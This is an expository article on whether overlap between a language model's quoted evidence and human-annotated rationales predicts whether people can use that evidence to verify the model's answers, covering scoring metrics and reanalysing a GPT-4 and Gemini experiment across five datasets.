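# Whether a rationale's overlap with human annotations predicts whether people can use it to verify a model's answer

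## Rationales, human annotations and the task of checking an answer

A language model that classifies a document or answers a question about it can also quote the passages that support its answer. Developers ask for these quotations partly so that a person can check the answer without reading the whole document. Researchers grade the quotations by comparing them with passages that human annotators marked as evidence. On some tasks, the quotations given with wrong answers match the annotators' passages poorly, and researchers have taken this as a hopeful sign that people could use quotations to catch a model's mistakes.

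Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, illustrate the idea with an invented case of content moderation. A model decides to remove a comment that praises the barbecue at a new restaurant and includes a swear word for emphasis. Suppose the model explains in its own words that the comment's use of the swear word is a personal attack, and the moderator reviewing the decision sees only this explanation. A longer version adds that the platform forbids personal attacks, so the comment must go. Both versions sound reasonable and give the moderator nothing to object to. If the model instead quotes the whole sentence about barbecue as its evidence, anyone who reads it can see that it attacks nobody.

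The case is persuasive, but it depends on how much the model quotes. If the model had quoted only the swear word, the moderator would have been no better off than with the explanation. The moderator finds the error by reading the sentence, without seeing any annotator's markings.

### The terms

A rationale is what a model shows in support of its answer. In most research on overlap, it consists of passages quoted or highlighted from the input, like the barbecue sentence. A free-text explanation is a justification in the model's own words, including a displayed chain of reasoning. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences whose correct label is "contradiction". In one, a white race dog runs on the track, and in the other it runs around his yard. A rationale might highlight "track"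 and "yard". The free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard," supplies the missing step. Free text can include knowledge that the input lacks, and it is usually easier to read. Wiegreffe and Marasović also report an objection that the word "rationale" implies a human-like intent that a model may not have, and some researchers prefer "highlight" for that reason.

A gold rationale is the set of passages that human annotators marked as evidence for the correct answer. For example, SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, contains the claim that gene expression does not vary appreciably across genetically identical cells. The gold rationale is a sentence in the accompanying research abstract that annotators marked because it contradicts the claim. It reports that such cells can have markedly different phenotypes (observable traits) even in a shared environment. An overlap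 score is any measure of agreement between the model's rationale and the gold one. Here, a model scores high if it quotes only the phenotype sentence and low if it quotes some other part of the abstract.

Annotators did not mark these passages to help a moderator or doctor check a model's answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses for human explanations: providing extra training data, training models to explain themselves, and evaluating the explanations that models produce. Some annotations had other purposes, such as those in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, which were collected to make sure that each question required reasoning over several sentences. Instructions also varied, with some annotators marking words that "support" a label and others marking words that were "essential" or merely "useful".

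The quality of a rationale can also be described by its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two. Suppose a review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous", and a model labels the review negative and highlights those two words. The highlight is plausible, since most people would have chosen the same words, but it may not be faithful, because the model may have based its label on something else in the review.

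In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) propose a test of whether the highlighted words mattered to the model. They delete those words, run the model again, and subtract the new probability of the original label from the old one. If the probability of "negative" drops from 0.95 to 0.40, the difference of 0.55 suggests that the words mattered. If the probability hardly moves, they probably did not. Researchers use overlap scores to judge how plausible a rationale is, and as DeYoung and colleagues point out, agreement with human markings does not establish that the model relied on the marked words. Even as a measure of plausibility, an overlap score is indirect, because nobody has asked a person whether the rationale is convincing.

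The reader is the person who sees the answer and the rationale, does not have the gold rationale, and must judge whether the answer is right. Verification means establishing whether a particular answer is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Ulm, Germany" when asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights the sentence of a biography that gives his birthplace. If the reader trusts the biography, that sentence is enough to verify the answer.

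Verification means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and a person can score high accuracy without doing either carefully. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) consider a model that is correct on 90% of questions. A person who accepts every answer without reading anything will be right 90% of the time but catch no errors.

Overreliance is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, as the moderator does by upholding the removal of the barbecue comment. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) contrast it with underreliance, which is rejecting an answer that is right. A moderator who distrusted the model so much that they left genuine abuse up would be underrelying on it. A rationale that only makes people more suspicious of every answer therefore reduces overreliance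 but increases underreliance.

Complementary performance means that a person and a model do better together than either does alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected earlier studies in which explanations appeared to help and found that almost none met this standard. In one study, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. They would have done better by always accepting the model's answer, so their improvement is not evidence that the explanations helped them tell its good answers from its bad ones.

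### Why a faithful rationale may be no help in checking

A rationale can help people check an answer even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a deliberately absurd example, a system that is meant to colour the parts of the input that mattered most. The system instead colours random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The colouring is unfaithful by design, yet users will soon find the coloured punctuation unconvincing, distrust the answers that come with it, and make better decisions.

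An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone check an answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a large linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A printout of all its weights is a faithful account of its decision, but no one could work through thousands of numbers to check a single case. They conclude that for one isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets a person verify the answer, though faithful explanations may help people learn a system's strengths and weaknesses over time. Faithfulness also matters when someone treats the explanation as an account of the model's reasoning, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who treats an explanation this way when a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

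Elbakian and Carton accept that rationales a language model writes on request lack faithfulness in the ordinary sense, because the quotation is just more text the model generates alongside its answer. They instead ask how well the correctness of the rationale predicts the correctness of the answer, which they call external faithfulness. In the SciFact task, for instance, the quotations would have high external faithfulness if wrong quotations reliably came with wrong answers, regardless of what happened inside the model. The name is slightly unfortunate, because the coloured punctuation could have a good deal of external faithfulness without being faithful in the ordinary sense.

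### The inference in three links

Behind the practice of showing evidence to reviewers lies an assumption that Elbakian and Carton spell out: a person can spot a mistake in an explanation more easily than in a bare prediction, and will then become suitably sceptical of the prediction too. Their own experiments involved no such person. They compared the rationales of two language models with gold rationales on five datasets, found that wrong answers came with lower overlap on several of them, and called the results a "hopeful outcome" for verification systems built on quoted evidence. They limited the hope to some kinds of data. Even so, getting from the measurements to the hope takes three links:

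1. Researchers can score a rationale by its overlap with the passages that annotators marked.
2. Low overlap scores go with wrong answers.
3. People who see the rationale can therefore tell right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers can test links 1 and 2 without any readers by using a program to compare a model's output with a dataset's correct answers and gold rationales. Link 3 is a claim about people, so such a comparison cannot establish it. To test it, researchers need to show participants a mixture of right and wrong answers, some with rationales and some without, and have them decide which to accept without seeing the gold rationales.

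Readers don't see the gold rationale, which is the obvious weakness in using overlap to predict whether they can verify an answer. A low score means that the model's passages differ from the ones human annotators chose, but the reader has only the model's. A quotation from the wrong part of a long medical article may look just as relevant as one from the right part. A reader who did have the gold rationale would often have little use for the model's, since the annotators' passages already point to the correct answer.

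Jacovi and Goldberg make a bolder claim than Elbakian and Carton, that any correlation between the plausibility of explanations and the model's performance will improve its users' performance. This seems obvious with coloured punctuation, because everyone can see the oddity. But the claim concerns what people find convincing, and overlap with annotations is at best a proxy for that. It also assumes that people look at the rationale and weigh it. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often will not do this when checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves.

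Link 3 can also hold in cases that link 2 leaves out. A model may quote exactly the passage that the annotators marked but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and an attentive reader may notice the error. The rationale would then have a high overlap score and be useful even though the answer is wrong.

### Where people review answers against shown evidence

Elbakian and Carton list moderation, grading and medical decisions among the tasks in which a human auditor should be able to review a model's output. In all three, the reviewer often relies on evidence that the model supplies. For moderation, the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that highlight the relevant clauses of a community's guidelines for a human reviewer. It proposes reserving reviewers' effort for hard cases, those involving cultural context or ambiguous intent. Those are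 probably also the cases in which it is easiest to find a plausible clause to support a mistaken decision.

Grading is similar. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) has the model propose scores and feedback while the instructor stays responsible for the final grade, and each score should be traceable to explicit criteria in the marking scheme. The EU's AI Act will require such human oversight for AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes, which it classes as high-risk, according to SwissCore's *AI Act takes effect on innovation and education*. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, override it, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, under the text of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The requirement will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article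 113*.

The practice is most developed in medicine. Many clinical question-answering systems attach citations to their answers, but *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) warns that professionals may not have time to check them and that simply seeing a citation can create a false sense of validation. It proposes showing short verbatim quotations, and tests whether each one appears in the source and fully supports the claim beside it. An automated procedure takes the user's place throughout, so the results don't show how a hurried doctor would interpret the quotations.

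That question has some legal importance in the United States, where certain software that advises clinicians escapes regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration interprets this criterion as excluding software for urgent decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review and time pressure makes people more inclined to follow an automated suggestion. For other software, it recommends plain-language descriptions of the data, the method and the validation results, along with relevant details of the individual patient. Some developers may also need to run usability tests to find out whether their design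 meets the criterion, according to the agency.

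## How overlap with human annotations is scored

Researchers score a rationale by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) it shares with the gold rationale, which is the text that human annotators marked. Let M be the set of tokens in the model's rationale and G the set in the gold rationale. Where annotators marked whole sentences, M and G can be sets of sentences instead.

- Precision = |M ∩ G| / |M|, the share of the model's tokens that are gold.
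- Recall = |M ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the gold tokens that the model found.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.
- Intersection over union (IoU) = |M ∩ G| / |M ∪ G|, the tokens that both marked divided by the tokens that either marked.

Suppose the gold rationale has 10 tokens and the model marks 5, of which 4 are gold. Precision is 4/5 = 0.80, recall is 4/10 = 0.40, and F1 is 0.53. The model and the annotators marked 11 distinct tokens in total, so IoU is 4/11 = 0.36. For any single rationale, F1 and IoU rise and fall together, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but IoU is lower unless both are 0 or 1.

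DeYoung and colleagues designed a measure for their ERASER benchmark that gives credit for near misses, since one extra token prevents an exact match but usually doesn't change the meaning. It compares spans, which are unbroken stretches of text. A model's span counts as a match if its IoU with some gold span is above 0.5. Precision and recall are calculated from these matches and combined into an F1 score called IoU-F1. If a model marks three spans, one of which matches one of two gold spans, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and IoU-F1 is 0.40.

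In the ten-token example, if the annotator and the model each marked a single span, the IoU of 0.36 is below the threshold. The model therefore scores zero, even if the 4 shared tokens are enough to determine the answer.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. DeYoung and colleagues tested two versions of a model on film reviews, one trained on human rationales and one trained only on the labels. The labels-only version had the higher token F1 (0.322 against 0.285), but the version trained on human rationales had about ten times the IoU-F1 (0.124 against 0.012).

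Some methods give every token an importance score instead of marking a set. For these, DeYoung and colleagues gradually lower a cut-off, calculate precision and recall at each step, and take the area under the resulting curve (AUPRC). A perfect ranking scores 1, but the score for a random ranking depends on how much of the text the annotators marked. On CoS-E, a set of short commonsense questions, one method scored 0.606, only slightly above the 0.594 for random importance scores. On Evidence Inference, where annotators marked little more than 1% of each medical article, random importance scores got 0.014.

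F1 has a similar problem with short texts. If the text in the ten-token example is only 20 tokens long, a model that marks every token gets an F1 of 0.67 and beats the model that chose carefully. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, therefore prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

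Kappa also counts tokens that both sides left unmarked as agreement, so it can change with the length of the text. The careful model's kappa is 0.30 in a 20-token text and 0.50 in a 100-token text, while its F1 is 0.53 in both. The model that marks every token has a kappa of 0.

These measures are still in common use. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) treats a higher token F1 as a sign of greater plausibility. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) reports AUPRC, token F1 and IoU-F1, along with a version of F1 that selects as many of the model's top-scoring tokens as the gold rationale contains. This makes comparisons between models cleaner, but it requires a gold rationale, which isn't available when a model answers a new question.

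### Scoring the answer and the evidence together

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) presents about 113,000 questions, most of which require information from two Wikipedia articles. For each question, crowd workers marked the sentences needed to answer it, called supporting facts. One question asks for the former band of the member of Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the release of its album "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun, and the annotation has five supporting facts. If a model cites four sentences and three of them are among those five, its precision is 0.75 (3/4), its recall is 0.60 (3/5) and its F1 is 0.67.

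The answer has its own precision and recall, counted over its words. Yang and colleagues multiply these by the scores for the evidence:

- Joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision.
- Joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall.
- Joint F1 = the harmonic mean of joint precision and joint recall.

If the model above answers "Malfunkshun band", its answer precision is 0.50 and its answer recall is 1. Joint precision is then 0.375, joint recall 0.60 and joint F1 0.46. *Compiled Memory* (2026) also reports a "joint F1" on HotpotQA but defines it as the answer F1 times the evidence F1. That gives 0.44 here, which is close, but the two scores are not interchangeable.

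Joint F1, which combines the answer and evidence scores, is reasonable for ranking systems that have to get both right. It can't show whether wrong answers tend to come with poor evidence, because an answer that shares no words with the correct one gets a joint score of zero however good its evidence is. Checking that requires keeping the two scores separate. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) makes the related criticism that such scores don't measure whether the answer and the explanation belong together.

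People do not get perfect scores either. Yang and colleagues had at least three more crowd workers redo 1,000 questions, and scored each question's original worker against whichever new worker agreed best. The original workers' answer F1 was 91.4 out of 100, but their joint F1, which also counts the evidence, was 82.6. The answer and the evidence both matched exactly on only 52.3% of questions.

### When the gold rationale is empty

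Some items have no evidence to mark. In WikiAttack, a dataset of comments by Wikipedia editors, annotators highlighted personal attacks, so a harmless comment should have no highlights. Claims in SciFact that the accompanying abstract neither supports nor contradicts should have none either. For these items, recall is zero divided by zero, and so is precision if the model marks nothing. F1 is therefore undefined unless evaluators assign it a value.

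The organisers of SemEval-2021 Task 5, a competition to find the toxic parts of online comments, decided that when the gold rationale is empty, a model scores 1 for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) gives this rule as a formula, and *ToxiSpanSE* (2023) follows it for toxic comments in code reviews. According to *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), 485 of the competition's 7,939 training posts had no toxic span, so the rule would determine the score for about 6% of them. DeYoung and colleagues avoided the problem of empty rationales in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, by deleting every claim labelled "not enough info".

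The choice can matter a lot. Suppose that 60 of 100 comments are attacks and 40 are harmless. The model averages an F1 of 0.80 on the attacks, marks nothing in 30 of the harmless comments, and marks at least one word in the other 10.

| Rule for the 40 harmless comments | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 if the model marks nothing, otherwise 0 | 0.78 |
| Always 0 | 0.48 |
| Leave them out | 0.80 |

The rationales are identical in all three rows. The competition's rule also gives no partial credit, so marking one stray word in a harmless comment lowers the score from 1 to 0. A model that mistakes a harmless comment for an attack will normally mark at least one word and score 0, which affects any reported correlation between overlap and correctness.

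A model can also return an empty rationale when there is evidence to find. Elbakian and Carton show GPT-4 doing this with the SciFact claim about genetically identical cells. It answered that the abstract had no relevant information and quoted nothing. The F1 is zero, the same as for a quotation from the wrong part of the abstract. The two cases differ for a reader, because an irrelevant quotation can mislead in a way that an empty rationale cannot.

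### What the annotations leave out

Annotators mark evidence for the correct label, not for the label the model chose. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence of an "entailment" pair, where the first sentence implies the second. For a "neutral" pair, they could highlight words only in the second. If a model wrongly labels an entailment pair as neutral and highlights exactly the words an annotator would choose for "neutral", its highlights cannot fully match the gold rationale, which includes at least one word from the first sentence. The lower overlap is therefore partly a result of the annotation rules. In MultiRC, by contrast, the gold sentences belong to the question and stay the same for right and wrong candidate answers.

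Annotators may also stop once they have marked enough evidence. DeYoung and colleagues describe gold rationales as generally sufficient for a judgement but not necessarily comprehensive. For three datasets, they paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the documents. The share of marked text in these documents was 19.1% for film reviews, compared with 7.5% under the original annotations, and 4.5% for Evidence Inference, compared with 1.4%. If a review condemns a film in two sentences and the annotator marked only one, a model that quotes the other scores zero, even though that sentence is also good evidence.

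Even when people agree on the evidence, they mark its boundaries differently. *LIREx* (Zhao and Vydiswaran, 2020) discusses a pair of sentences, correctly labeled "contradiction", in which a man stands on his motorbike and a man is sitting in a car. If the annotator highlights "in a car" and the model highlights "car", precision is 1, recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.50, although the model has found the word that matters. Another annotator might highlight "sitting" for the equally good reason that a man cannot sit and stand at once, and the overlap with "car" would then be zero.

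Zhao and Vydiswaran checked their model's highlights using both F1 and human judgment. The highlights had an F1 of 61.9 out of 100. Two people then looked at 100 random examples and judged that the model's highlights contained the key information from the gold ones about 90.5% of the time. This shows that F1 undercounts good matches, but because the judges could see the gold rationale, it doesn't show how the highlights would look to a reader who couldn't.

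*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) finds that annotators sometimes choose the same label for different reasons and sometimes choose different labels for the same reason. In one example, the labels are "neutral" and "contradiction", although both explanations depend on whether the scene is in Colorado.

When several people annotate a text, researchers have to merge their highlights into one gold rationale. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) use two versions of HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. One version keeps every token that any annotator highlighted, and the other keeps only the tokens that all of them highlighted. Suppose three annotators highlight "car", "a car" and "in a car", and the model highlights "car". The model's F1 is 1.00 if the gold rationale contains only the tokens all three annotators highlighted, 0.67 if it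 contains the tokens most of them highlighted, and 0.50 if it contains every token any of them highlighted.

Agreement among annotators also gives a rough idea of what a good score is. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with a reference rationale, usually the majority's, and found F1 scores from 0.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, to 0.87 on FEVER. A model's F1 of 0.6 would therefore be about as good as a person's on BoolQ but poor on FEVER. *LIME-LLM* (2026) reports lower agreement for hate speech than for film reviews, where words like "terrible" are easy to pick out.

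### Human rationales on tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Scoring by overlap treats human rationales as the gold standard, but *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) found on six datasets that they often do not do well on two other common tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is 1 minus the drop in the model's confidence when it is given only the rationale. If its confidence in "attack" is 0.95 on the whole comment and 0.85 on the highlighted words alone, sufficiency is 0.90. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the rationale is removed from the text, as in the deletion test from ERASER. For both measures, the paper counts a rise in confidence as no change.

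They tried four kinds of model, and the most accurate was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. With RoBERTa, the comprehensiveness of human rationales was only about 0.3 to 0.5, so the model often stayed fairly confident without any of the text people had marked. Sufficiency was higher, for instance 0.77 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC, but on five of the six datasets it was lower with RoBERTa than with much simpler models.

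Annotators caused some of these failures. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the human rationale leaves out the album's title and has a sufficiency of 0.005. In one abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator missed a second insult, so deleting the marked one barely changed the model's output, and comprehensiveness was 0.001.

Other failures come from the model or the test. Annotators marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction in a pair of sentences about a man on a couch, which seems reasonable, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned that the words conflict. An empty rationale for a harmless comment got a sufficiency of 0.971 because a model that assumes comments are harmless gives the same answer when it sees no text. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the scores against the model's output on empty input. After the correction,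 the human rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than empty input.

They also deleted random tokens from the rationales, a few at a time, to see how quickly the scores fell. For film reviews, sentiment snippets and personal attacks, the results suggested that human rationales contain a lot of redundant evidence, so any one of several marked phrases would be enough. This is a problem for recall, which falls with every marked phrase that a model's rationale omits.

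Results are no more stable with newer models. Kamp and colleagues ran the sufficiency test with four small language models on six datasets. On average, BERT was more confident with the full text than with the human rationale alone, while ModernBERT was more confident with the rationale alone. The same human markings can therefore look insufficient or more than sufficient, depending on the model. These tests also give models fragments of text unlike their training data. A low score shows that the markings work poorly for the model, but a person might still find them clear.

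F1 treats missing evidence and irrelevant tokens alike, so a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.6 give the same score as the reverse. For at least one model, missing evidence did more harm. In *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021), BERT's accuracy on MultiRC rose from 68% with the full text to 74% with only the human rationales. This gain disappeared when about 40% of the rationale's tokens were removed, whereas adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. Even with complete human rationales, BERT was wrong 26% of the time, including in some cases that it got right with the full text.

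### Language models compared with people

Brandl and Eberle asked four open models to classify texts and then quote the words that supported their answer. The models are small and dated by now, with between 7 billion and a few tens of billions of parameters. On English film reviews, three of them agreed moderately well with human annotators (kappa 0.53 to 0.60), while the fourth, Mixtral, reached only 0.32 to 0.35. Agreement was generally lower on news articles about forced labour, with a kappa of 0.24 to 0.44 for signs of physical and sexual violence, which have fairly distinctive vocabulary, and only 0.06 to 0.16 for "abuse of vulnerability".

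For film reviews, Brandl and Eberle told the models the maximum number of words to return, based on the human count for each text. They set this limit because the models otherwise returned about 80% of the words in a review, whereas people had marked about 30%. They also asked for rationales only when the model had classified the text correctly, so their results don't show whether the quoted words differ when the model is wrong.

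*Learning to Explain* (2026) compares a language model's highlights with small hand-labelled sets and reports an F1 of 0.66 for film reviews and 0.88 for judgements of grammar. It then uses the model to annotate more text and discards every item the model labelled incorrectly. In *LIME-LLM*, a language model also drafted the rationales for these two tasks, and two people checked a subset. Overlap with "gold" rationales made this way partly measures agreement with another model.

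Agreement on answers does not guarantee agreement on reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of moral judgements, Gemini matched the majority label of human annotators nearly as often as Claude did, but its reasons differed considerably more from theirs than Claude's did. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) finds a closer link in grading, where the models whose scores were nearest to the human ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also tended to write justifications more similar to the human ones. But both papers compare models rather than individual answers, and a model that matches people better on average in both answers and reasons may still give convincing reasons for its mistakes.

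Elbakian and Carton kept the wrong answers. Even among GPT-4's correct answers, the average F1 of its quotations ranged from 0.85 on WikiAttack to 0.37 on HealthFC, a set of health claims paired with medical documents. Some of their averages for Gemini 1.5 should be read with care. On Evidence Inference, its correct answers average 0.83 for F1, but 0.63 for precision and 0.61 for recall. An item's F1 cannot exceed the midpoint of its precision and recall, so an average F1 of 0.83 is impossible if all three figures cover the same items under the same rules.

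## Whether wrong answers come with poorly overlapping evidence

Overlap scores can only help people catch mistakes if the scores tend to be lower when the model is wrong. Elbakian and Carton tested this with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On SciFact and WikiAttack, overlap was far lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but much of that difference probably comes from items that have no gold evidence to match. On Evidence Inference, the difference is smaller but easier to trust because annotators quoted evidence for every label.

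### The experiment

Elbakian and Carton use "external faithfulness" to mean how well the correctness of a rationale predicts the correctness of the answer. They modelled the term on the distinction between internal and external validity in experiments. Their standard for a moderation system is that if someone can prove the quoted evidence incorrect, the prediction should be incorrect too. They test a weaker requirement, that the average overlap is lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

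They drew 300 items from each of five datasets:

- SciFact: does a research abstract support a claim, contradict it, or contain no information about it?
- WikiAttack: is a comment a personal attack?
- MultiRC: is a proposed answer to a question about a short text true or false?
- Evidence Inference: according to a medical article, did one treatment significantly increase an outcome compared with another, significantly decrease it, or make no significant difference?
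- HealthFC: does a medical document support a health claim, refute it, or contain too little evidence?

Each model ran under seven conditions. In the first, it received only the task. In the second, it also received two solved examples for each label. In the next two, it also had to quote evidence, either before or after giving its answer. In the last three, it received the gold rationale with the document, the gold rationale without the document, or the document with the gold rationale deleted. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in five of these conditions, all with solved examples.

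| Dataset | Answer only | Quotes evidence, then answers | Document plus gold rationale | Gold rationale alone | Gold rationale deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3% | 86.1% | 88.7% | 82.7% | 66.3% |
| SciFact | 84.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% | 90.7% | 63.3% |
| WikiAttack | 77.7% | 74.3% | 81.3% | 91.7% | 53.3% |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9% | 88.8% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 72.1% |
| HealthFC | 73.3% | 78.3% | 94.7% | 85.0% | 67.7% |

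The models usually quoted real text. A program searched the document for each quotation, and an item counted as a failure if the model returned no valid one. GPT-4 failed on 2% or less of the items in MultiRC, SciFact and WikiAttack, but on 15% in HealthFC and 40% in Evidence Inference. Elbakian and Carton used a different version, GPT-4 Turbo, for the last two datasets, which have long documents, so the change of version may partly explain the higher failure rates.

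Quoting failures may also explain why GPT-4 seems to gain 7.9 points on Evidence Inference from quoting evidence first, which Elbakian and Carton call a substantial benefit. They left out the 121 items on which quoting failed, so the 88.8% accuracy with quoting is 159 right answers out of 179. If GPT-4 had got about 69% of the omitted items right, its accuracy on all 300 would have been the same as without quoting. That is quite possible if the articles that are hard to quote from are also hard to understand.

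Leaving out the failures also removes a possibly useful warning. A program can detect an invented quotation without any annotations by searching the document for it. The paper has no figures on whether answers with invented quotations were wrong more often.

### Overlap for right and wrong answers

The next table gives GPT-4's average scores when it quoted evidence before answering, first for right answers and then for wrong ones.

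| Dataset | Number of answers (right, wrong) | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 249, 50 | 0.76, 0.11 | 0.84, 0.12 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| WikiAttack | 223, 77 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.18 | 0.94, 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference | 159, 20 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.48 | 0.62, 0.33 |
| MultiRC | 253, 41 | 0.71, 0.59 | 0.84, 0.63 | 0.68, 0.62 |
| HealthFC | 199, 55 | 0.37, 0.29 | 0.44, 0.36 | 0.38, 0.29 |

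The difference in F1 is statistically significant on every dataset except HealthFC. HealthFC is also the only dataset where even right answers came with poorly overlapping evidence, so a low score there would be weak evidence of a wrong answer. Elbakian and Carton found that its English labels did not always match the original German verdicts, so before the experiment they had GPT-4 propose new labels and then labelled each item by hand.

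The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro look similar on SciFact and WikiAttack, where F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.14 and from 0.82 to 0.16. Its other results are hard to interpret, because five of Gemini's ten average F1 scores are impossibly high for the precision and recall reported with them. For wrong answers on Evidence Inference, for example, the paper gives an F1 of 0.81, a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.41. None of GPT-4's averages has this problem, so the argument here relies on GPT-4's results.

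Elbakian and Carton report overlap only for the condition in which the model quotes evidence before answering. GPT-4 was 3 to 6 points more accurate on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC when it answered first, so a developer might well prefer that order. The link between overlap and correctness could be stronger or weaker when the model answers first, since it would be selecting evidence to support an answer it had already given.

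### Wrong labels on items with no gold evidence

On SciFact and WikiAttack, GPT-4's recall is about the same for right and wrong answers, but its precision is far lower for wrong ones. Taken at face value, this means that when GPT-4 was wrong, it still found nearly all of the gold evidence but included a lot of irrelevant text. Dividing recall by precision suggests that for wrong answers it quoted roughly six times as much text as the annotators marked on SciFact and five times as much on WikiAttack. For right answers, it quoted about as much as they did.

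A simpler explanation is that harmless comments in WikiAttack and "no information" claims in SciFact, both of which are common, normally have no gold evidence to find. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SciFact, reports 112 "no information" claims among the 300 in the part of the dataset that Elbakian and Carton sampled from. In WikiAttack, according to Carton and colleagues, highlights cover on average less than 5% of the words in harmless comments, compared with 35% in attacks.

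If the model calls a harmless comment an attack and quotes part of it, precision is zero and F1 will normally be zero too. Recall is undefined, but many programs would set it to 1 because nothing was missed. GPT-4's wrong answers show this same pattern of high recall, very low precision and very low F1.

Elbakian and Carton do not explain in the paper how they scored empty gold rationales, so this is an inference, though it fits the numbers closely. The table below splits GPT-4's 50 wrong answers on SciFact into three hypothetical groups.

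| Hypothetical type of error | Number | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The abstract has no gold evidence, but GPT-4 quotes something | 32 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The abstract has gold evidence, but GPT-4 quotes nothing and answers "no information" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 quotes good evidence but confuses "supports" with "contradicts" | 8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average of the 50 errors | | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
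| Average in the paper | | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.11 |

On the same assumptions, about 80 of GPT-4's right answers were "no information" with nothing quoted, which would score a perfect 1. The other right answers must then average an F1 of about 0.65 to bring the overall figure to 0.76, so the eight quotations in the third group are at least as good as those that came with right answers. The whole gap in F1 between right and wrong answers could therefore arise even if GPT-4 never quoted worse evidence when it confused "supports" with "contradicts". Other splits, including some with a real difference in quality, would also fit the averages.

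WikiAttack has only two labels, so every error is either a false alarm or a missed attack. An average recall of 0.92 over 77 errors means at most six had a recall of zero, so GPT-4 can't have missed many attacks by quoting nothing. It could have quoted the insults and then called the comment harmless, but that would normally give high precision, and the average F1 of 0.15 implies that precision was low. Most of the errors were therefore probably false alarms. The average F1 may be above zero because some comments labelled harmless have a few highlighted words.

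The accuracy figures also support this. GPT-4 did much better on WikiAttack when it saw only the gold rationale (91.7%) than when it saw the whole comment (77.7%). For most harmless comments the gold rationale is empty, which reveals the answer. Help with finding the insult would be unlikely to explain such a large gain, since the comments are only about 50 words long. On MultiRC, true and false answers to a question have the same gold sentences, so the gold rationale doesn't reveal whether an answer is true, and adding it to the document didn't raise accuracy.

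This matters for verification because the score then gives the same information as the correct label. Anyone who knew that the gold rationale was empty would already know that the comment was harmless. In the barbecue example, the full sentence exposes the mistake and the swear word alone doesn't, yet both have an F1 of zero.

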